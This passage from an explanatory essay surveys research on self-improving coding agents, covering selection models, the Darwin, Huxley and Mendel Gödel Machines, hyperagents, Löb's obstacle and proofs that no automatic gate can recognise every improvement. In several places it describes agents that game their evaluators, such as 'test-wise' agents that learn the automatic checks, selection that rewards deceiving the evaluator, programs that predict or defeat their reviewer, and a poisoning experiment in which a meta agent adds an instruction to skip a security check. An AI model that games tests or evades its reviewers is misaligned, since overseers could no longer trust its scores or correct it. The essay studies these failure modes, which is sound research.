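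Locking is also a condition on the design matrix, which people don't control in this model. A firm could impose it from outside by reserving a tenth of each program's descendants for frozen copies. It might also cap the total number of frozen copies to keep some agents redesigning, but the theorem would no longer apply, because a program's descendants would then depend on how many frozen copies were already running as well as on its own fitness.

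The best reachable fitness can be well below the best possible fitness. Suppose every program descended from the root edits only its own tools, and no amount of tool editing gives a fitness above 3. A different training procedure might give 5, but if no program on the tree ever proposes one, f* is 3 and the population converges to 3. A firm that started from a different root might have a different f*. The standard theory of evolutionary algorithms, which breed solutions to a problem inside a computer, has a similar restriction. *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) explains that an algorithm that always keeps its best candidate will eventually find the best solution, provided that its variation can reach every possible solution. In Harris's model, locked copies keep the best candidate, but nothing ensures that the programs can reach every design.

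The guarantee also fails when fitness has no upper limit. Harris describes a main line of programs whose fitness grows extremely fast. Of each program's descendants, 10% are locked copies, 10% are the next program in the line, and 80% are programs with a fitness of zero. Each new program in the line is so much fitter than all before it that its descendants far outnumber the older locked copies. About 80% of each generation therefore has a fitness of zero, while the few fittest programs make average fitness grow without limit. Harris proves that with η-locking and unbounded fitness, the average must reach arbitrarily high values, but doesn't know whether it can also keep dropping back to low ones.

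Whether fitness has a limit depends on how people score the programs. A test suite of 200 tasks has a maximum score of 200. A score based on how many times faster a program makes training code run, or on how much money an agent earns, has no obvious ceiling.

Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to fitness, not to what people want. For example, Harris shows that if fooling the evaluator adds to a program's fitness, selection can maximise deception too. Harris suggests automated, objective tests as a partial remedy.

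### What the model leaves out

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions or compete strategically. They can't merge code from two lineages or reuse part of an earlier system, and they can't change how they design successors in response to rivals or people.

Real agents already do some of this, and it seems to help. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, compared two ways for coding agents to rewrite their own harnesses. In one, modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine, each new agent had a single parent and could learn only from that parent's record, much as in Harris's tree. In the other, agents evolved in pairs, and each saw the code changes, failed attempts and test results of both. On each benchmark, both methods produced the same number of agents and used the same language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set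 of real software problems that people have confirmed are solvable, the score started at 20.0% and reached 56.7% with the tree and 71.0% with sharing. On a test covering several programming languages, the tree reached 68.3% and the sharing agents 88.3%. The group method also chose its parents partly for novelty, so sharing may not explain the whole gap.

*The View from Nowhere* (2026) bases each proposed change on successes, failures and earlier modifications from the whole population. It reports stronger agents at a lower running cost.

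Sharing conflicts with an assumption of the theorems as well as with the picture of a tree. In Harris's model, what a program designs depends only on its own code, so we can work out the future of its lineage without knowing what else is running. If an agent can copy a neighbour's file viewer, that future also depends on its neighbours. The agent may design something it would never have produced alone, which changes the best reachable fitness. An improved agent with two parents also belongs to two lineages, and the model has no rule for dividing the credit between them.

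Including people's responses in a model can also change which systems selection favours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), which cites Harris's model as related work, treats humans and AI systems as populations that affect each other's growth. In its model, an AI system that helps people uses resources it could have used to reproduce, so it is less fit in the short run. But the copies in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can disable many of them at once. People then decide which systems to restore. If they favour those that helped them, helping makes a lineage more likely to recover, and selection can favour helping even though it slows reproduction.

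That advantage disappears if people can't tell which systems helped, or if AI systems learn to restore themselves. It can also weaken as the AI population grows, because people have a limited capacity to restore systems. None of this can happen in Harris's model, where a program's fitness doesn't depend on how many programs or people there are.

### A fitness function that never changes

When the selecting environment includes machines, the most restrictive assumption is that the fitness function is fixed. A locked copy's code never changes, but its fitness can change if the test does. When the firm's engineer replaced the automatic checks, the test-wise agent's score fell from 140 to 118, although the agent itself had not changed. Harris's proof requires every locked lineage to keep multiplying by the same number, so it fails if the test can change like this. A population that had converged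 under the old test would also struggle to adapt to the new one, because hardly any of its members could still redesign themselves.

A second model from the same two economists starts with such a change. In Lo and Zhao (2026), *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, each member of a population chooses between two actions, and only those whose choice suits current conditions reproduce. A lineage grows fastest when the fraction of its members choosing an action equals the probability that the action succeeds. In their example, that probability changes once, from 40% to 60%. At that point, only one member in 10,000 already behaves in the way that is now best. Lo and Zhao then count the generations until the population recovers 99% of the growth it lost.

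| How the population adapts | Generations needed, on average |
|---|---|
| Natural selection alone | 145 |
| Selection, plus learning that offspring inherit | 22 |
| Selection and inherited learning, plus one self-designed variant per generation | 6.2 |

Self-design can adapt a population to a new environment very quickly, which Harris's theorems neither predict nor rule out. But Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves some way towards the right behaviour, while Harris allows a program to design successors that are worse in any way. Much of the difference between rapid progress and endless decline comes from Lo and Zhao's assumption.

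Speed also doesn't help if the evaluator has the wrong target. Suppose it rewards agents for choosing the action 55% of the time when 60% is best. Lo and Zhao prove that the agents then converge on 55% as fast as they would have on 60%, and that trying more variants gets them there sooner. The few agents that behaved correctly from the start eventually outnumber the rest, because reproduction in this model depends on real success and not on the evaluator. But with these numbers their lineage grows only about 0.5% faster per generation, so it would need roughly 1,800 generations to go from one in 10,000 to half the population.

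In that model the conditions change once, and the evaluator's target, right or wrong, does not change. Harris's fitness function never changes either. His convergence theorem therefore applies at most to selection by a fixed rule, such as a test that people choose once and never revise. If machines keep rewriting the test, a program's fitness can change with every generation, and there may be no single best reachable value for the population to converge to.

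## Should a design be judged by its own score or by its descendants?

Nobody can observe a lineage exponent, because it describes growth over infinitely many generations. A firm usually has a test score for each agent, and it has to decide from those scores which agents should design the next ones. That works if the agents that do better on the test also design better successors.

The philosopher David Chalmers stated a general version of this assumption in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His proportionality thesis is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The argument for an intelligence explosion needs something like it. Suppose the first system designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. If design ability rises in proportion, every later system can do the same, and ten generations multiply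 intelligence by about 2.6. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), every successor is less than 22% more intelligent than the first system.

Using test scores to choose which coding agents produce successors depends on the assumption that agents that are better at fixing other people's programs are also better at improving their own code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

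The original Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark. Their system works like this:

1. It keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one simple coding agent. That agent has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files.
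2. It picks a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that have high scores and few working children.
3. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Children that pass this check attempt 50 more tasks, and on one benchmark the strongest go on to 140 more.

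The weights of the language models never change. In step 2, an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it passes and n is its number of working children. An agent that passes 50% and already has four working children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that passes 40% and has none gets 0.27, so it is nearly three times as likely to be the next parent. No agent's chance falls to zero unless it has a perfect score.

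After 80 rounds, the best agent passed 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored below their own parents. A rule that kept only versions that beat their parents would have ended that line.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of 50 tasks.

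| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the agent with the highest score | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Always choosing the top scorer as the parent lowered the SWE-bench score by about ten points, a first sign that the best performer isn't always the best parent. The version in which the starting agent made every edit tests the narrow thesis more directly. It gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench, even though its editor never improved. The other 11 points suggest that improved agents are also better editors. About 51% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent did all the editing. A single SWE-bench run takes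 about two weeks, so the experiment is slow to repeat, but three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap between versions on that benchmark is probably more than noise.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues justify using a coding benchmark by pointing out that an agent made of code improves itself by coding. That is true of carrying out a change, but deciding what to change is a different skill. In their system, a separate model makes most of those decisions, following instructions that people wrote and no agent can edit. The benchmark therefore only has to measure how well an agent carries out changes, which is the easier half of self-improvement.

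### A high score and a poor lineage

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, used the family trees from finished runs to measure how well an agent's own score predicts the best score among its descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's trees, the correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot. A correlation of 0.285 means that differences in agents' scores account for only about 8% of the variation in their best descendants' scores. In the trees of the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), a similar system that always edits the top scorer, the correlations were 0.444 on SWE-bench and 0.274 on Polyglot. All four correlations give more weight to agents with more test results.

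The correlations are rough evidence about the proportionality thesis. All the agents in a tree descend from one ancestor, so their scores cover a narrow range, which tends to lower the correlations. But both systems edit high scorers more often, which gives those agents more chances to have a good descendant and tends to raise the correlations. The results are a good reason not to treat score as design skill when choosing among close relatives, but they don't show whether a much more capable model would be a better designer.

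Wang and colleagues propose choosing parents by clade metaproductivity (CMP), where a clade is a lineage. They define it as

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ]

where U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ passes in the long run. The maximum is over agent *a* and all the descendants it has when the budget runs out, and E is the average over the ways the search might go. An agent with a CMP of 0.7 is one whose lineage we expect to contain, by the end, an agent that passes 70% of tasks. (This is for a search that returns the truly best agent. The general definition uses whichever agent the search would select.)

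Nobody knows that number while the search is still running, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by pooling all the tests that agents in the lineage have taken and dividing the number of passes by the number of tests. Suppose agents X and Y have two children each, and every agent has attempted 20 tasks.

| | Own score | Children's scores | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12/20 = 0.60 | 4/20 and 5/20 | 21/60 = 0.35 |
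| Y | 9/20 = 0.45 | 13/20 and 14/20 | 36/60 = 0.60 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would choose X as a parent about twice as often as Y, because X has the higher score and they have equally many children. The pooled rate favours Y. One advantage of the pooled rate is that it uses more data. X's lead of three tasks in 20 could easily be luck, while Y's lineage leads by 15 tasks in 60. But most of the extra tests are of other agents, so they help only if related agents tend to be similarly promising.

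After every test, the Huxley-Gödel Machine decides whether to run another test or create another agent. It allows roughly N^0.6 agents after N tests, or about 55 after 800. It chooses which agent to edit by Thompson sampling, which means it draws a random number for each agent from a bell-like curve centred near the lineage's pooled rate and picks the agent with the highest draw. The curve is wide for a lineage with few tests, so a little-tested lineage sometimes wins, and it narrows as results come in. Between X and Y, Y would win more than 99% of the draws. The curves also narrow as the budget runs down, so lineages with lower rates are less likely to win near the end.

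Judging an agent by its descendants makes no difference until those descendants have been built and tested, because an agent without children has only its own results to pool. Y's better child, at 14/20, would therefore be more likely to be chosen than Y itself.

The pooled rate is also an average, whereas CMP depends on the best agent in the lineage. Suppose agent Z scores 9/20 and its two children score 18/20 and 0/20. Z's pooled rate is 0.45, well below Y's, although its best child is the strongest agent of all. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces this problem by testing agents more often when their own records are promising. If Z's strong child takes 60 more tests and passes at the same rate, its score becomes 72/80 and Z's pooled rate rises to 81/120, or 0.675.

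Wang and colleagues repeated the correlation test with the pooled rate, after removing the agent's own results and the whole branch that contained the best descendant, so that the estimate couldn't include the result it was meant to predict. The correlations were 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. The comparison still isn't quite fair, because each method grew its own tree. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA were both tested with the agent's own score as the predictor but got different correlations, so the tree clearly affects the result.

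All three systems then started from the same agents and had 800 tests each.

| | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | stuck in repeated errors | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench, which is weak evidence that its search rule is better. Its saving in computing time is much larger, though some of that comes from running edits and tests in parallel. A longer run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also passed 40.1% of 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor, so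 the gain wasn't limited to the tasks used in the search.

### CMP and the lineage exponent

In a finished tree, neither the best score in a lineage nor the lineage exponent can rise from parent to child. The pooled estimate can, and here it rises from 0.60 for Y to 0.70 for its better child.

CMP and the lineage exponent can still differ completely. In Harris's chain where each program designs one successor half as fit as itself, the root is the best member of its lineage. If fitness is the test score, the root's CMP equals its own score, while its lineage exponent is zero. An engineer can stop the search and keep the root, so the bad descendants do no harm beyond the resources spent on them, but in Harris's model only the descendants remain.

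CMP also depends on the budget. Suppose one lineage jumps to a score of 0.70 and stays there, while another starts at 0.45 and gains 0.02 per round. With a budget of five rounds, the first has the higher CMP, 0.70 against 0.55. With 20 rounds, the second is ahead, 0.85 against 0.70. The exponent doesn't depend on the budget, so it is more useful for forecasting which designs will eventually fill a population, while CMP is more useful to a firm that wants one good agent by the end of the quarter.

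Neither a design's own score nor its descendants' scores can correct for a bad test. The firm in the earlier example would have preferred the file-viewer agent if it had judged by lineage, but only because that agent's descendants scored higher on the same 200 tasks. If descendants inherit the ability to figure out the automatic checks, their lineage will look productive, and pooling its results will reward that ability several times.

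### Better evidence for each edit

How well an agent's descendants perform also depends on the information the agent has when it edits itself. In the Darwin and Huxley systems, each edit starts from the log of one failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley system's way of choosing parents and adds two kinds of comparison.

One comparison is between an agent's attempts at different tasks. Suppose an agent fails one task that requires finding a file, editing it and running the tests, and another that requires running the tests and reading an error log. Running the tests is the only step the tasks share, so the fault is probably there. In the other comparison, an agent that failed a task sees how a member of a different lineage handled it, then writes its own version of whatever worked.

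The Huxley and Mendel systems started from the same agent, and each had 200 tests and 24 new agents. On 60 Polyglot tasks, Huxley raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and Mendel raised it to 93.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, Huxley raised it from 68.3% to 73.3%, and Mendel raised it to 78.3%. Mendel's Polyglot score was 79.7% without the comparison across tasks and 74.6% without the comparison across lineages. The agents evolved on Polyglot were also tested on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that was not used to evolve them. Their common ancestor passed 16.7%, the Huxley agent 13.3% and the Mendel agent 26.7%. Liu, Liu and colleagues caution that they could do only a few independent runs, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

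If the Polyglot gap is even roughly right, CMP depends on more than the agent. The same ancestor, with the same rule for choosing parents, had a best descendant that scored 78% or 93% depending on what its descendants could see while editing. A productive lineage is therefore weak evidence that its founder was a good designer, because the setup that people built around it may explain the result.

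### An editor that can edit itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at changing its own code. That assumption looks much weaker outside programming, since getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at changing its code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the editor part of the program it edits. A hyperagent has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

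On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. Other tests were more telling. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In another, it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's behaviour while the robot learns to move. Median scores on held-out tasks rose from 0 to 0.71 for the papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 for the robots. When the original meta agent had to make every edit, the final scores were only 0 and 0.21.

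The starting agent scored zero on papers because it didn't answer in the required format, so its score didn't reflect what it knew about papers. Part of the early gain came from learning to use that format.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving agents in general. From each of five earlier runs on papers and robots, they picked one hyperagent based on how much its descendants had improved on it, giving less credit for gains that took more generations. They moved it to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The meta agent, which could no longer change, had 50 attempts to produce a better grader. They moved the two halves of the hyperagent separately to see which half mattered.

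| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to papers and robots gained nothing when they moved to mathematics. The new graders also started at zero because of formatting, so part of the 0.62 again comes from getting the format right. Formatting can't explain all of it, though, because a grader that people had designed for this benchmark scored only slightly higher, at 0.67. The hyperagents had developed methods that would help with almost any project, such as tracking which changes raised the score and keeping notes on why an earlier attempt went wrong.

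The advantage didn't clearly last. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing and ran the search for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers conclude that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. People still chose the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents. A later system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, lets the evaluators change too.

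### What would count as a better improver

An editor that never changes can also produce a long series of better agents, so in autumn 2026 several researchers proposed stricter tests of whether the editor itself gets better.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, measures a system by what it can achieve with a given amount of work and a given amount of outside information. A round of improvement shows positive recursive gain if it meets two conditions:

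- The system must have helped to produce its successor, so that changing some part of the system would have changed how the successor came about.
- The successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a larger one with the same resources.

Suppose an agent that passes 120 of 200 tasks needs 100 hours of computing to design one that passes 130. If the new agent can design one that passes 140 in 80 hours, there is recursive gain, provided we accept that the two improvements are comparable. If it needs 150 hours, there is none, even though the score rises by ten both times. Sunehag measures each improvement from the system that made it, because otherwise the second agent would get credit for starting closer to 140.

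Recursive improvement, in this sense, requires such gains over successive generations. These gains can't continue indefinitely if the improvements stay the same size. If the first improvement takes 100 units of work and every reduction saves at least one whole unit, there can be at most 99 reductions in a row. After that, the improvements have to get bigger. Sunehag constructs a search program that passes the test for several rounds by keeping an index of what it has already sorted, so that each search reduces the work needed for the next.

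The definition is based on work rather than time. A company that keeps adding computers can release better models faster every year even if each improvement takes more computing than the last. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before concerns time, so it can't by itself establish recursive gain.

In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review of robot learning, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) distinguish gains that come from the robot that learns, the procedure that trains it, and the improver that revises the procedure. Suppose an improver has kept notes from ten earlier repairs. To test whether the notes made it a better improver, we give the same new failures to one copy with the notes and one without. Each copy writes a training procedure, and we compare the procedures on identical robots with equal budgets. Luo and colleagues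 call the copy without the notes a frozen-knowledge control.

A harder test is whether the improved improver can improve itself. We let it rewrite itself twice from the same starting point, once with the notes and once without. Suppose robots trained by its procedures succeed in 70% of grasps before either rewrite, 76% after the rewrite with notes, and 73% after the rewrite without them. The improver passes because 76% is higher than both other figures. If the rewrite without notes had also reached 76%, the gain would have come from an extra round of editing, not from anything the improver had learned. Luo and colleagues find that no physical study they reviewed has isolated a gain of this kind.

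Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, likewise want separate evidence for an update, for its successors and for a better improver. A single update needs a check that the gain is real. Claims about successors require tracking them over time, because harmful changes can also be inherited. They describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a few poisoned benchmark tasks led a hyperagent's meta agent to add an instruction to skip a security check. Later generations inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. To test whether the improver itself is better, Pu and colleagues recommend starting two continuations from the same point with equal budgets, one using the old improver and one using the new. The resources used to develop the new improver are counted separately.

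### Which experiments pass

The Darwin, Huxley and Mendel systems all produced better agents, and some of the gains carried over to tasks the search hadn't used. The Huxley and Mendel experiments mainly compare search methods that people wrote. They show that choosing parents by lineage and giving them better evidence can help, but they don't test whether the fortieth agent is a better designer than the first.

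The Darwin Gödel Machine included what Luo and colleagues call a fixed-improver control, in which the starting agent made every edit. The result was 39%, compared with 50% when the editor could change. This indicates that changing the editor helped over the whole run, but it doesn't show what the later editors had learned or whether each improvement took less work than the one before.

The experiment in *Hyperagents* that transfers only the meta agent comes closest to the paired comparison that Pu and colleagues recommend. It kept the starting task agent, the new job and the number of attempts the same and changed only the improver. The result is good evidence that the later meta agents were better improvers than the original, but it falls short of Sunehag's definition in two ways. It compares the first meta agent with a distant descendant rather than a producer with its immediate successor.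 Also, 50 attempts by a meta agent that consults its notes may take more computing than 50 by one that has none.

It also doesn't meet the harder test from Luo and colleagues, because the meta agent couldn't change while it worked on the mathematics problems. The 200-round run allowed changes, but it showed no clear advantage and had no control for what the meta agent had learned. The missing experiment would let one experienced meta agent rewrite itself once with its notes and once without, then give the original and both rewrites the same new job and computing budget.

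## Can an automatic test recognise every improvement?

All the self-modifying agents described so far relied on a benchmark to tell better agents from worse ones, and a benchmark can get this wrong. A gate is an automatic procedure that must stop and either accept or reject a proposed successor. No gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else for programs in general. People can make this possible by narrowing the job, for example by putting a time limit on every test, but then nothing that happens after the limit counts.

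### Proof before every rewrite

The original Gödel machine may change any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will raise its expected utility. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, starts it off with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a second part that searches for proofs. People supply the axioms, the statements that a proof may take for granted. They cover:

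- how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the program's own initial code
- whatever people know about how the environment responds to the machine
- the rewards, and the costs of computing and acting
- the utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life
- the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and logic

The machine then looks for a rewrite together with a proof of this statement:

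utility of switching to the new code now > utility of keeping the current code

Keeping the current code means continuing to search, so the expected reward for keeping it already includes the gain from any better rewrite the machine would find later. Suppose one rewrite gains 5 units of reward but rules out another that would gain 8 and that the search would soon find. Making the first rewrite is then worth less than continuing to search, so a machine with true axioms can't prove that it should switch, and it waits for the second. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite that passes this test globally optimal. His theorem assumes only that the axioms don't contradict one another, but if they are wrong about the world, a rewrite with a valid proof can still do harm.

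The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility. If a rewrite makes part of the proof search twice as fast and takes only a moment to install, it may be easy to prove that the change is worth making.

Finding the proof may take a long time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs many small proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones more time. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions might get one part in 10²⁰ of the total running time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search could take about 10²³ steps, or some 3,000 years at a trillion steps a second. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal only in the sense that this factor of 10²⁰ doesn't grow as the proofs get harder.

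Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a machine can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from them, even with unlimited computing power. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Its proofs also depend on the utility function. If people defined utility as the number of tasks passed out of 200, the machine might prove that becoming test-wise was an improvement.

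### Trusting a successor that uses the same axioms

A successor will meet situations that its parent never considered, so the parent needs a general reason to trust it. Suppose both agents take an action only if they can prove from the same axioms that it is safe. The parent can show that its successor will follow this rule. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the parent must also prove that any action that can be proved safe from the axioms really is safe.

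The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why the parent can't take that last step. Let S be the statement that some action is safe. If a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can already prove S. The argument goes:

1. Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S is true".
2. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical job. From these two facts it can prove S. So if L is provable, S is provable.
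3. We assumed that if S is provable, S is true. So if L is provable, S is true. But that is equivalent to L, so we have proved L.
4. Since L is provable, S follows from step 3. The system can carry out all of these steps itself, so it has proved S.

The argument also works if S is "1 = 2". A system that could prove that all its own theorems are true would therefore prove that 1 = 2.

The parent could use stronger axioms than its successor by also assuming that the successor's axioms prove only truths. But the successor then has to give its own successor even weaker axioms. If the first agent starts with ten such assumptions, the eleventh has none left and can't approve a successor.

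Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. They were studying "tiling" agents, which approve successors with much the same design and goals as their own, so that the pattern repeats. Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced their paper, reports that technical methods can get round the obstacle but only partly solve the underlying puzzle. There was still no good rule for agents that reason with probabilities.

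Some replies change the logic. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, finds the restrictions odd. We might allow a machine to act once it has proved A, and also once it has proved that A is provable. But if it proves only that one or the other holds, without learning which, it is still not allowed to act. Weaver uses a weaker notion than truth, calling statements "assertible". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include the self-referring sentences that Löb's argument needs, and proposes two logics that stay consistent.

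Other replies don't require certainty. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this by sketching conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests something similar about estimators whose conclusions stay open to revision. Evidence that a good argument exists could change their estimates before anyone has found the argument.

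Yudkowsky wanted something like proof because small risks add up. Suppose each self-modification passes a statistical test but still carries an independent 0.1% chance of disaster. After 1,000 modifications, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Proofs don't add a risk at every step, because 1,000 proofs from the same true axioms are all correct.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, still use statistical tests, but limit the risk of wrongly accepting a change across the whole series. If the total allowance is 5%, for example, the first change could get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, so that the sum never passes 5%. Later changes therefore need stronger evidence, and the system has to run more tests or reject more real improvements. This addresses Yudkowsky's point about accumulation, but only for errors in whatever the test measures, so the allowance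 doesn't cover a rare disaster that never comes up in testing.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that work on one abstract model would probably never apply, because so many AI designs are possible. Yudkowsky defended such work by arguing that people who can't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power are too confused to build a real chess program. The commenter has a point about the logic, since today's coding agents edit themselves without proving anything. But the problem of trusting a successor that nobody can fully simulate remains, and Pu and colleagues list it among the open questions for improvers based on language models.

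### A program that is good only if rejected

An agent that insists on proof will miss some improvements. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether any other automatic gate could avoid both missed improvements and false ones. Let p be the current program, q the proposed one, and J the true score. They define two properties:

- A gate is **sound** if J(q) > J(p) whenever it accepts q.
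- A gate is **complete** if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

Moser and colleagues prove that no gate that always stops can be both sound and complete. A gate can easily be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything.

In the proof, a program's true score is 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The current program p outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate q first runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong.

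| Gate's decision on q | q's output | q's true score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | The gate accepted a program no better than p, so it isn't sound |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | The gate rejected an improvement, so it isn't complete |

The program q runs the gate on its own code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, and q always stops because the gate always stops.

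The same proof works for any true score that depends only on what programs do, not on how they are written, and that ranks at least one program above another. Adding q to a list of exceptions doesn't help, because the gate plus the list is a new gate, which fails on another program. Every gate makes infinitely many mistakes, because if it made only finitely many, a long enough list of exceptions would correct them all.

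As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, this first result is close to a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, such as "outputs 1 when given 0". If some programs have the property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Once we fix p, "better than p" is a property of this kind. The newer proof adds an explicit candidate that uses the gate to decide how to behave, and Moser and colleagues extend the idea to searching for improvements.

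A firm is unlikely to meet an agent like q, which works well only when rejected, but q is an extreme case of a more ordinary kind of agent, one that can predict its reviewer. An agent can learn to do this from the reviewer's past decisions or comments on earlier proposals, without seeing the reviewer's code.

### Searching, randomising and hiding

A firm doesn't need a verdict on every candidate if it can find one that is better. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a searcher that reads the proposer's code and must return an improvement whenever the proposer's list contains one. They construct a list in which the first proposal is a program q and every other proposal is p, the current program. When q runs, it checks what the searcher returns for this list. If the searcher picks q, q outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the searcher picks anything else, or nothing, q outputs 1, so the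 searcher has missed the only improvement on the list.

Random decisions don't help either. Suppose a gate flips three coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on any candidate. There are only eight possible sequences of flips, so a program that uses no randomness can run the gate on all eight and follow the majority, which is always right. This program would be a sound and complete gate, and we have just seen that none exists. The same argument works for any number of coins, provided that the gate always stops.

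Repetition makes a noisy check more reliable. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives a bound on the error. If a single run is wrong at most a third of the time, the majority of 101 independent runs on the same candidate is wrong less than 0.4% of the time. But the repeated check still accepts the same candidates, only more consistently. Asking one AI judge the same question 101 times may not achieve even this reliability, because the bound requires the errors to be independent.

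Hiding the gate's code defends against a particular attacker by making it harder for a proposer to construct the bad candidate q. The gate still isn't sound and complete, because q exists whether or not anyone can find it. Every published decision also reveals a little about the gate. A gate that keeps a record of earlier candidates and changes its standards has a similar weakness, because in each state it can reach, some program defeats it. If the developers cut off all feedback from the gate, the proposer couldn't construct q, but it also couldn't learn from its failures.

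### What a time limit restores

The impossibility proof depends on programs that can run without a time limit. Moser and colleagues show that a searcher can succeed if there are limits on the running time of each program, the number of proposals, and the time taken to produce each proposal. The searcher runs the current program and then each proposal up to the time limit, and returns the first proposal that scores higher. With 50 proposals and a limit of a million steps for producing each proposal and for running each program, this takes at most about 101 million steps.

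Under these limits the contrary program q causes no problem. To do the opposite of what the searcher decides, q has to run the searcher, which takes longer than q's time limit because the searcher tests many programs. So q runs out of time and scores 0.

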